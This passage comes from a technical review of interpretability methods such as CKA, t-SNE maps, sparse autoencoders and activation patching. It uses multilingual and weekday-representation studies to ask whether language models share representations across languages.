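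They also built a tree from the CKA scores and, like Singh and colleagues, found recognisable groups, such as Latvian with Lithuanian and Estonian with Finnish. But they concluded that most languages share a common space. The trees are similar, so the disagreement is about the trend across layers and the absolute scores. Their tree also joins the Baltic and Finno-Ugric languages, which belong to different families, though several are spoken around the Baltic Sea. The groups may therefore reflect contact between languages or similarities in the text, as well as ancestry.

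*High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison of this kind on newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 31 languages. In Aya Expanse, t-SNE showed little overlap between languages in the first and last layers but much more in the middle layer, where English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian. The trends were consistent at perplexities of 5, 15, 30 and 50.

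They also compared each neuron's values across languages, using Del and Fishel's neuron-wise correlation. Correlations were strong between languages with plenty of training data and weaker when either language had little. They were also stronger between languages from the same family or region. These results broadly agree with the map, where most of the overlap was between languages with plenty of data and some sentences lay outside the overlap.

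Wilie and colleagues assume that overlap on a t-SNE map implies closeness in the full space. That is too strong, because the loss hardly penalises placing unrelated points together. They do, however, count neighbours in the full space for two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Their score for a language is

2BR / (B + R)

where B is the share of its sentences whose ten nearest neighbours include at least five other languages, and R is the share of other languages that occur among the neighbours of any of its sentences. R is easy to satisfy, since one stray neighbour out of nearly 10,000 is enough for a language to count. If R is 1, a B of only .2 still gives a score of .33. The score also doesn't check whether the neighbours are translations.

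When Wilie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on mathematics problems in one language, this score fell from about layer 4 onwards, and the languages overlapped less on the t-SNE map. When they froze the first 12 layers during fine-tuning, the score stayed near its original level and the map kept most of its overlap. The map and the neighbour counts therefore changed together when the network changed, which is better evidence for the map than a single map that matched the counts would be. With English as the training language, freezing also raised average accuracy in the other languages from 20.4% to 26.7%, but Wilie and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not predict transfer.

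### Subtracting the language means

An offset affects a map but not CCA or CKA, so removing it from real activations shows how much of the gap visible in a map it explains. Libovický and colleagues argue that a language's mean captures what most of its sentences share, such as frequent function words, while content varies between sentences and largely averages out. Subtracting the mean should therefore remove much of the language's identity and little of the meaning. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) does this for both [CLS] and averaged vectors, so it does not rely on one form of pooling.

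In Libovický and colleagues' sentence-matching test, though, subtracting the means improved results only modestly. Without parallel sentences, the means can differ by topic as well as language. Chang and colleagues warn that topic differences are likely to affect the directions that separate languages in their data, which is ordinary web text.

Chang and colleagues went further and changed activations inside XLM-R. For each of 88 languages, they found the subspace that passes through the mean of its activations and contains most of their variation. Projecting activations from one language onto another language's subspace made the network much worse at predicting hidden words. But when they first moved the subspace to pass through the original language's mean, projecting in the middle layers made predictions only moderately worse than using the language's own subspace did, so most of the damage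 had come from using the wrong mean.

The offset also influences which language the network produces. Chang and colleagues shifted activations by the difference between two languages' means and projected them onto the target language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens that belonged to the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share from the original language fell from 75% to 21%. Subtracting the offset therefore removes information that later layers use. The experiment did not check whether the new words were correct translations.

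The same network can appear to mix languages or separate them, depending on which directions a plot shows. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. In layer six of XLM-R, one such direction separates languages, while two others show each token's position in the text, along which the languages overlap. In layer two, the activations group into nouns, verbs and adjectives regardless of language.

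These are all linear projections, which cannot create a gap that isn't in the activations. A neighbour embedding combines every direction into one set of distances, so whether the colours mix depends on which differences contribute most to those distances. Chang and colleagues conclude that the languages do not directly occupy a shared subspace, and that finding what they have in common requires projecting the activations onto particular directions. In the terms used here, the languages are largely aligned but do not overlap.

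### A CKA score near zero in a network that transfers

A year after recommending CKA or SVCCA with averaged vectors, Del and Fishel found a network for which CKA was very misleading. They trained three versions of XLM-R from scratch on 50 million sentences in English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in where they applied normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer. One of them, Normformer, has extra normalisation steps.

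In the two other versions, CKA between languages was fairly high at every layer. In Normformer, it rose over the first layers, then dropped sharply and stayed near zero from layer 6 to layer 12. Retraining Normformer from a different random start gave the same result. A reader of these scores would conclude that Normformer's upper layers process each language separately.

The network's behaviour does not support that conclusion. After fine-tuning on English XNLI examples, Normformer scored 79% in English, 72% in French and 71% in Bulgarian. The other versions scored 72% in French and 70 to 72% in Bulgarian. In layers 6 to 12, matching English sentences to their French translations still succeeded more than half the time. CKA remained low in layers 6 to 11 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not restored the similarity.

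PWCCA and SVCCA gave scores of about .5 to .8 in the same layers, so the low values come from something specific to CKA. Del and Fishel suspect CKA's weighting by variance, its normalisation, or both. A few extreme sentences could also be the cause, since they can bring CKA close to zero without changing CCA or sentence matching much. Del and Fishel do not report recomputing CKA without such sentences.

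A low CKA score isn't enough to conclude that a network treats languages separately. PWCCA isn't necessarily a better measure in general, since it contributed to the misleading result for [CLS] vectors.

### Comparing each neuron with itself

Del and Fishel proposed Average Neuron-Wise Correlation as an alternative. It averages the absolute value of each neuron's correlation between languages, and it assumes that each neuron has the same role in every language. They justify this assumption mainly by arguing that a classifier fitted to English can work on French only if it is roughly true. The measure also shows which neurons contribute most to the similarity, whereas CCA and CKA mix the neurons' contributions.

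Removing the sign is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. Del and Fishel argue that the next layer can reverse a negative correlation with a negative weight. But that layer applies the same weight to both languages. If a neuron's value rises with some feature in English and falls with it in French, a negative weight reverses both, and they still move in opposite directions. A signed average would fit the argument better, and the formula Wilie and colleagues print keeps the sign. Both versions also ignore differences between languages in each neuron's mean and scale, which can affect a classifier fitted to English.

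In multilingual BERT and XLM-R, the measure rose to about .7 and then declined slightly. It also remained high in the upper layers of Normformer, where CKA had collapsed. Chance correlation is a much smaller problem for this measure than for CCA, since unrelated neurons would average only about .008 with 10,000 sentences. But translations tend to share length, numbers and punctuation, so a score of .7 may not reflect meaning alone. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network would help separate these influences.

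Del and Fishel then applied the measure to nine larger models: four versions of XLM-R (270 million to 10.7 billion parameters) and five XGLM models (564 million to 7.5 billion), which predict the next token. Similarity rose and later fell in all nine, so the pattern is not limited to networks that predict hidden words. However, the tests compared English only with French, German, Russian and Estonian. Wilie and colleagues found weaker correlations for languages with little data, which suggests that the pattern is less uniform than it appears from these four pairs.

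Del and Fishel accepted the measure partly because it showed the expected rise and fall in multilingual BERT and XLM-R. But they did not test it on a network known to keep its languages separate, so it is unclear how reliably a low score would identify such a network.

Related neuron-level measures do have some connection with performance. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) introduces a score called NeuronXA, which correlated more strongly with multilingual benchmarks and transfer than scores based on sentence vectors did. The paper warns that the quality and diversity of the parallel sentences can affect the score. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) followed the BLOOM language models through training and found that overlap between the neurons for different languages correlated closely with zero-shot transfer, including strong correlations for individual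 language pairs at every model size. But overlap and transfer may both increase because a model improves with training, so the correlation does not establish that shared neurons cause transfer.

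## Do maps of concepts and features show how a network organises concepts?

Researchers map digits, game situations and days of the week the same way they map languages, but the conclusions are harder to check because few concepts have anything like parallel sentences. Maps also differ in whether a point represents a single input, an average over many inputs, or a direction in activation space.

### What one point stands for

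On most concept maps, each point represents the activation of one image or prompt, and neighbouring points represent inputs with similar activations. Two concepts are merged, in the sense that they overlap, if inputs from one are neighbours of inputs from the other about as often as they would be with shuffled labels. But neighbours may share a background colour or prompt length rather than a concept.

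An activation atlas starts from such a map, usually of an image classifier, and lays a grid over it. A program averages the original activations in each cell, then generates an image that would produce roughly that average. In the resulting sheet of small synthetic pictures, fur may shade into feathers, for example. The averaging can itself create blended pictures that look like merged concepts. If the map puts an activation of (1, 0) for a wheel and one of (0, 1) for a face in the same cell, their average is (.5, .5), and the atlas shows a mixture that no real image may ever produce. This is a real risk because neighbour embeddings penalise false neighbours only lightly. One can check for it by measuring how far the activations in a cell lie from their average.

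Feature maps show directions instead of inputs. Researchers find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a long list. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give its loss for an activation x as

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀

The matrix E turns x into m numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of D is a direction, called a feature, and the autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up the columns, each weighted by its number. The second term counts the features in use, and λ sets the penalty for each. In practice a smoother penalty replaces the count. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method on a small one-layer language model. It split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000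 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

Both teams published UMAP maps of their features. Neighbours on such a map are features with similar directions, so they change an activation in similar ways. They may be active on different inputs, such as "Monday" for one and "Tuesday" for the other. Two features that are always active together can have perpendicular directions and be far apart on the map.

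A feature map merges two concepts if a single feature responds to both. Whether this happens depends partly on m, the number of features, which the researcher chooses. An autoencoder with 500 features may have to use one for both anger and irritation, while one with 50,000 can give each its own. An autoencoder can also split one concept across many features. Engels and colleagues argue that it will tend to do this for a two-dimensional structure, because the training penalty is lower for one feature pointing in exactly the right direction than for two in combination. A tight cluster of features may therefore represent a single concept.

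One can check whether two features are close by calculating the cosine between their directions, without a map. Engels and colleagues form clusters by linking every pair of features whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treating each connected group as a cluster. UMAP therefore can't have created the groups.

### Two clusters for every digit

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues compared maps of image classifiers with the classifiers' accuracy. They used three image datasets, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). For each network, they ran t-SNE on the last hidden layer's activations for 2,000 test images. They computed the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to the same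 class as the point. Random positions would give about 10%.

| Images and type of network | Neighbourhood hit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 53.4% | 79.2% |

On SVHN, the more accurate network had the more clearly separated map. The relation is looser across datasets, where the CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate than the fully connected SVHN network but had a much lower neighbourhood hit. Some agreement between accuracy and separation is unsurprising, since training pushes the classes apart and the output layer classifies these activations with linear boundaries. According to Rauber and colleagues, clear separation implies that the classification task is easy, but a task can also be easy when the map separates the classes poorly.

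They also mapped networks before training. On MNIST, the map of an untrained network already had a neighbourhood hit of 83.8%, and a map of the raw pixels had 89.1%. Most of the separation on the trained network's map could therefore have come from the images. On SVHN, the hit rose from 20.9% before training to 67.0% afterwards, so that map is much better evidence of what the network learned.

The SVHN maps showed two clusters for each digit. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. To test this interpretation, they applied an edge filter, which makes outlines bright whichever side is darker, and trained the networks again. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for the fully connected network and by 0.65 for the convolutional one. These results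 are good evidence that contrast caused the split, but weaker evidence that the split had caused errors, because the filter also removes colour and much of the shading.

The split also shows that separate clusters need not mean separate concepts. The convolutional network usually labelled both kinds of 3 correctly, even though they lay in different clusters. In its last hidden layer, one neuron closely associated with the digit 3 responded mainly to 3s on a light background. The network seems to have detected the two kinds at least partly separately and combined them only at the output.

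### Maps of game states

In a well-known t-SNE map from 2015, each point is a state of the Atari game Space Invaders, placed according to the last hidden layer of DQN, a network that learned to play from the screen. The colours show the future score DQN predicted. States with similar predictions tend to lie together, including some whose screens look quite different.

Part of this pattern follows from DQN's design. Its predictions are weighted sums of its last hidden layer's activations, so nearly identical activations have to give nearly identical predictions, even in an untrained network. The neighbours that look different are more informative, since their activations could have been far apart and still given the same predicted score. But a few selected examples don't show how common such neighbours are. Measuring that would require counting them in the original activations.

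Later researchers drew more ambitious conclusions from such maps. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) describes earlier work in which researchers coloured a t-SNE map by hand-made features of the game, inspected it manually and concluded that DQN groups its states into a hierarchy. The paper proposes replacing this inspection with an explicit, simplified model of how play moves between groups of states. The advantage of such a model is that its predictions of the next group can be compared with actual play.

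Comparing two players is harder, because the map shows only one network's activations. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) raises this problem and instead maps the contents of the game console's memory, which mean the same thing for every player. Such a map can show which situations each player reaches, but not how either network represents them.

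Differences between the inputs can also produce clusters. *Policy Distillation* (2015) uses t-SNE to map one network's activations on ten Atari games, and finds separate clusters for the games in both the first and the last layer. It acknowledges that the separation in the first layer may come from the diversity of the inputs. Because the games' screens look different, the map can't show whether the network uses the same concept across games, such as an enemy to avoid. The paper also reports more variation within each game in the last layer, but the map can't establish that because t-SNE uses a different distance scale for each point.

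### A strong property can hide a weak one

A map can miss a property entirely even when the network uses it without error. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to output an easy property, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both perfectly. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

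On a PCA plot of this layer, the points form two clusters that match the easy property exactly. The hard property has no visible effect, so a researcher who coloured the points by it might conclude that the network does not use it. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann kept only the first two principal components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its accuracy on the hard property fell to chance. It rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

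A calculation shows how much each property affects a neighbour embedding. Suppose the total variance is 1 and the two properties, each true of half the inputs, explain .50 and .05 of it. The average squared distance between two inputs is then

- .9 if they agree on both properties,
- 1.1 if they differ only on the hard one,
- 2.9 if they differ only on the easy one.

A difference in the hard property moves two inputs only about 11% further apart, compared with about 80% for the easy one. Whether t-SNE shows the hard property depends on how many directions the remaining variance is spread over. If there are many, other differences between inputs largely even out, and 11% can be enough to determine which points are neighbours. If there are few, those differences outweigh the hard property. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that t-SNE displayed the hard property somewhat better than PCA when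 there was only one easy property, but that t-SNE hid it too when there were enough easy properties.

The hard property accounted for a small share of the variance but was no less important to the output. Adding a suitable vector to the activations could reverse every hard answer without changing any easy one, and this took a smaller change than reversing the easy answers did. The more strongly represented property isn't always the simpler one. In a test with images of single objects, one type of network represented shape most strongly, although it learned colour faster.

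A strong property can also dominate a similarity score, as sentence length did in the earlier CKA example. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues describe a network trained on both an easy and a hard task that appeared very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

### Wording, length and the choice of examples

The risk is greatest for abstract concepts such as harm or truth, because examples of them usually differ from counterexamples in other ways too. Suppose a researcher maps 500 harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones and sees two clean clusters. If the harmful requests are twice as long and mostly begin with "Write a guide to", the network could separate them without representing harm. Similarly, false statements may mention rarer names than true ones or contain more negations.

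Matched pairs, such as "How can I get into my own locked car?" and "How can I get into my neighbour's locked car?", remove much of this difficulty because they have nearly the same length and wording. If the map still separates many such pairs, style is a less likely explanation, although the network might be responding to the word "neighbour's". Harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", can test this. If they fall among the harmful requests, the clusters reflect vocabulary.

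Colours make the confusion harder to notice. The map of harmful and ordinary requests would look the same if its legend read "long" and "short", so the picture alone can't show which legend is right. Engels and colleagues note that earlier researchers reported a single direction for truth in a model's activations. Finding a direction is more useful than finding a cluster because researchers can apply the direction to new statements of a different form, or change an activation along it and observe the output.

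### The circle of weekdays

The days of the week are the best-studied case in which a linear projection suggested a structure that researchers could then test. Engels and colleagues grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early language model, rebuilt the activations from each group, and plotted the results on pairs of principal components. In the plots for one group, the days formed a circle in calendar order. Months and years of the twentieth century also formed circles in order in the plots for other groups. The circles usually appeared on the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the features were active.

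Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups, with up to four plots for each, so chance has to be considered as an explanation for the circles they found. Seven days can lie around a circle in 360 orders, if we ignore the starting point and direction. If all 4,000 plots had shown weekdays in random positions, about 11 would have had them in the right order. Only a few groups can have concerned weekdays, so chance is unlikely but possible. The 12 months have about 20 million possible orders, which rules it out. The team also ranked the groups by a score that ignores the labels and measures whether a plot's two dimensions can be separated into simpler parts. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

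To test whether models use the circle, they turned to two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

where a is the number of the day. They then replaced Monday's point with, say, Thursday's and set the rest of the activation at that word to its average over all prompts. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, the circle is enough to tell later layers which day to start from. In early layers, this intervention shifted the models' preferences almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

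A circle alone doesn't show that a model can do the calculation. GPT-2 has the circles but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

Even a model that solves the problems may not do so by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The sum forms at the last word of the prompt in layer 18, but a circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from month problems into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases and never named a month. (They counted answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114, which were a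 common side effect.)

The two results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day, which should change the answer regardless of how later layers do the addition, so their experiment shows that models can get the day from the circle. It doesn't establish their stronger claim that the circle is the basic unit of the computation, and for Llama 3.1 the evidence is against that claim.

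### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle also suggests that positions between two days have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with better controls. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases of the same length but unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

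They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle, halfway to the next day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. This suggests that the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

PCA could have misled a reader here as well. When the prompts varied both the hour and the day, the first component varied with the hour, and the circle of weekdays lay on the second and third components. A plot of the first two components would have shown the circle from the side, with some days on top of others.

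Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. They caution that researchers don't fully understand why such stable regions occur. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not extend to continuous ones such as colour.

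In their last experiment, Gupta and colleagues used nearly 33,000 short web passages, each ending in a weekday. In the plane of the circle, the activations for any one day were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 of the circle's radius from their centre, while the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. They then ended every passage with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the passage's average activation across the seven. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, much as a language offset shifts all the sentences of a language. A neighbour embedding of the raw activations keeps these shifts, so it could group the passages by topic and make it look as if the model has no clear representation of weekdays.

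## How can one show that a network uses a shared representation?

The activations at one layer don't depend on the weights of the layers above it. Replacing every weight above layer 8 of multilingual BERT with a random number would stop the network from working, but it wouldn't change the activations at layer 8 or any map, CCA score or CKA score calculated from them. These maps and scores therefore can't show that later layers use the activations in the same way for every language.

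Later layers may not use information even when it is present and perfectly aligned. Suppose each activation holds two copies of a sentence's meaning. The first has a large variance and is the same in every language. The second is much weaker and occupies different coordinates for English and French, and later layers use only this second copy. Because the first copy dominates both the map and CKA, the map would mix the colours and CKA would be close to 1, but changing that copy would not affect the output. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that their own similarity scores might reflect a by-product of training that has no effect on what the model does.

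### Classifiers trained on one language

An easy test is to train a classifier on one language and apply it to another. A researcher collects activations for English sentences with singular and plural subjects, fits a linear classifier, and applies it unchanged to activations for French sentences. The classifier computes a score w·x + b for each activation x and predicts "plural" if the score is positive. If it does nearly as well on French as a classifier trained on French, the direction w separates singular from plural in both languages. This result rules out cases like the quarter turn in the opening section, where two languages align perfectly but no coordinate has the same meaning in both.

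Failure is harder to interpret, because a language offset c adds w·c to every French score. Suppose English plurals score 1 and singulars −1. If w·c is 3, French plurals score 4 and singulars 2, so the classifier calls everything plural and is right half the time, even though w separates the French sentences perfectly. Subtracting each language's mean would raise its accuracy to 100%. If the classifier still fails after that, the languages probably encode grammatical number in different directions.

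A classifier's success doesn't show that the network uses a shared representation either, because the classifier is only a stand-in for the network's later layers and may rely on something that correlates with the plural, such as sentence length.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used a variant that shows what the classifiers rely on. They trained a separate classifier for each grammatical concept, such as number or tense, in each of 23 languages, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and kept the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Classifiers for the same concept in different languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features (50% of the two sets combined). One feature was among the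 most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The autoencoder has more than 22,000 features, so two random sets of 32 would hardly ever share one. But different concepts also shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, so some of the overlap may not be specific to a concept.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama 3 classifiers fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it nearly as far, to 64%. The classifiers clearly depend on shared features, but the model may not. The researchers noticed that some features with a strong effect on a classifier had no similar effect on the text the model wrote.

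### Transfer after fine-tuning

Zero-shot transfer tests whether the network's own layers use a shared representation. If what they learn from fine-tuning on English also works in Swahili, they must process the two languages' activations alike in at least some respects. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence of such transfer in safety training, where training a model to produce less toxic text in one language also reduces toxicity in others.

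Poor transfer may mean that the network processes Swahili separately, or only that it handles Swahili badly, for instance because its tokenizer breaks the words into fragments. Fine-tuning a second copy on Swahili helps to distinguish the two, because poor results there too suggest a general weakness in Swahili. Good transfer can come partly from names, numbers and borrowed words that the languages share. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so the result applies to the changed version.

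*From Neurons to Semantics* represents each sentence by its active neurons and calculates a score, NeuronXA, from how often translations are each other's nearest neighbours. With only 100 sentence pairs per language, the score correlated at .85 with transfer after fine-tuning, but languages with plenty of training text probably do well on both measures.

*From Neurons to Semantics* also includes a t-SNE map of 100 Chinese and English sentence pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. The two languages were clearly misaligned with ordinary sentence vectors, and the gap was smaller with neuron-based vectors. Sentence matching on the same collection, across languages with plenty of data, was consistent with the map. The share of pairs matched in both directions rose from 17% with ordinary vectors to 58% with neuron-based ones. On a more varied collection, however, ordinary vectors already reached 84%, and neuron-based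 ones reached 87%. The misalignment on the map may therefore be due as much to the choice of sentences as to the model. The paper did not test either representation with an intervention.

### Changing an activation in the running network

Interventions test the network's later layers directly, without retraining them. A researcher runs the network on an input in one language, saves an activation from one layer, and uses it to change the activation at the same layer while the network processes an input in another language.

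Activation patching replaces one activation with another to test whether the new one is enough to change the output. If an activation from a German prompt makes a model write the corresponding word in Chinese, later layers can use it even though it came from German. Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it. If the removal damages plurals in both English and French, both languages depend on that direction. Adding a vector, often called steering, tests whether it pushes the output the same way in both languages. For comparison, a vector from the same language shows how large an effect to expect if the representation is fully shared, and a random vector of the same length shows the effect of disturbance alone.

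If an intervention has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or the same information may reach the output by another route. A null result is therefore much weaker evidence than a specific, predicted change.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts that contain five example translations and then a new word to translate. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, at one of the model's 32 layers at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely output depended on the layer:

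| Layer of the copied activation | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The last result is unsurprising, since by then the copied activation contains the first prompt's whole answer. The middle result is more informative because the output language changed while the concept stayed the same. This suggests that the last token's activation encodes the output language from about layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 16.

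To change only the concept, Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at the word to be translated. The model then wrote "book" in Chinese, as long as the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier. This could mean that the activations hold a concept independent of language, or that they hold a German word, which the model can translate into Chinese.

They separated the two explanations by averaging. If an activation is the sum of a concept part z and a language part, the average over k languages is

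z + (1/k) Σ (language part of language i)

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a blend of different things and translation should suffer. The researchers averaged activations from five prompts with different input and output languages, and the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging several prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise it.

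One of the five input languages in this test was Chinese, so the average included an activation for the very word the model had to write, which could explain part of the rise. A second experiment, in which the model had to define a concept, is more convincing. For definitions in English and French, none of the averaged activations came from a word in the same language as the definition. The definitions were about as good as those from an ordinary prompt, or better, when scored by their similarity to reference definitions.

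The improvement from averaging also appeared in five other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All these experiments used simple concepts with a common word in each language. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that have no equivalent in many languages, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Steering other languages with English words

Wu and colleagues both measured similarity and intervened, so we can check whether the two kinds of evidence agree. They compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. Cosine similarity was higher for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. They also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier activation to find which word is closest to it. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its activations from about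 layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word.

The intervention was to subtract Llama 3's activation for "Bad" from its activation for "Good" and add the difference, or its opposite, while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The English words shifted the sentiment about as well as Spanish or Chinese words did, and damaged the text no more. In the worst case for Spanish, the disfluency score rose from 7.4 to 8.8 with the English words and to 10.5 with the Spanish ones, though the score varied by about 2 between runs.

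The intervention therefore supports the similarity scores. But sentiment is a broad property, so a common direction for it doesn't show that the languages share more precise meanings.

Wu and colleagues ran a more specific test with arithmetic. For a prompt such as "4=1+", they used activations for the English words "three" and "two" to push the next number from 3 down to 2. At the best intervention strength, the models wrote "2+1" or its equivalent in over 90% of 846 cases, so they adjusted the rest of the sum to keep it correct. Merely swapping one digit for another would have made the sum false. English words also steered Python code, though in at most 67% of 159 cases.

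A PCA plot had suggested this result, because activations for such prompts passed near the English number words before reaching the digits. The plot alone was weak evidence, because its axes came from the output vectors of only 20 number words and digits. The similarity scores for arithmetic were a poorer guide to where an intervention would work. They exceeded the baseline most in the early and middle layers, and the gap then shrank towards zero, but the successful interventions were at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2.

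### Features that several languages share

In addition to using classifiers, Brinkmann and colleagues changed features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one multilingual feature per concept and set it to a multiple of its highest natural value. This often turned present tense into past tense or a singular into a plural, and it rarely affected other concepts. For some concepts, though, changing one feature was often not enough. On more natural sentences, some interventions failed or made the model produce nonsense.

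The results broadly agree with the feature overlap, but the researchers had to adjust the strength for each concept and language. If later layers used a feature identically in every language, one strength should have worked for all of them.

Anthropic ran comparable interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, using English, French and Chinese prompts that ask for the opposite of "small". Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. A third swap changed only the output language. Across translated paragraphs, the overlap in active features between languages was greatest in the middle layers, which is further evidence of a shared representation.

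Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified analysis of all three. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the original prompt, although the answer in each language began to change at about four times their original strength.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, asked whether such sharing depends on English. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model with no English at all. A cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's layers using sparse features, let them trace how features affect one another. They scored each feature by

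−Σ p log p / log 5

where p is the share of its activity that falls in each language. A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, one equally active in two scores .43, and one active in a single language scores 0.

The average score was highest in the middle layers of these models, including the one trained without English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. Sharing therefore doesn't require a dominant language. But the score can't show what the features do, since a feature that responds to commas could also score close to 1.

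Their interventions support the language-specific part of the account. They switched off one language's features in the late layers and added those of another, which made words in the second language much more likely. Getting exactly the right word usually required changing more features or searching over intervention strengths. Their claim that such interventions can "reliably" shift the output language is stronger than these results support.

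They also fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German. In each case the late-layer features changed most, as one would expect if the middle layers were already shared. But without a model fine-tuned on English for comparison, it is unclear whether the late layers would change most whatever the language.

### Languages that are separable but not independent

If concepts and languages occupy different directions, the directions for different languages may still interact. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied this in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used four Germanic and four Romance languages, which give 28 pairs. For each pair, they took words and their translations and averaged the differences between their output vectors, the vectors a model uses to score possible next words. They compared the resulting directions with

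⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the covariance in this way reduces overlap that arises only because the vocabulary varies more in some directions than in others.

When two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were mostly nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence that the network represents languages separately, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about .016. The exceptions are more informative, since they tended to involve related languages. Spelling explains some of them. For example, German capitalises its nouns, and its directions overlapped with a direction for capital letters.

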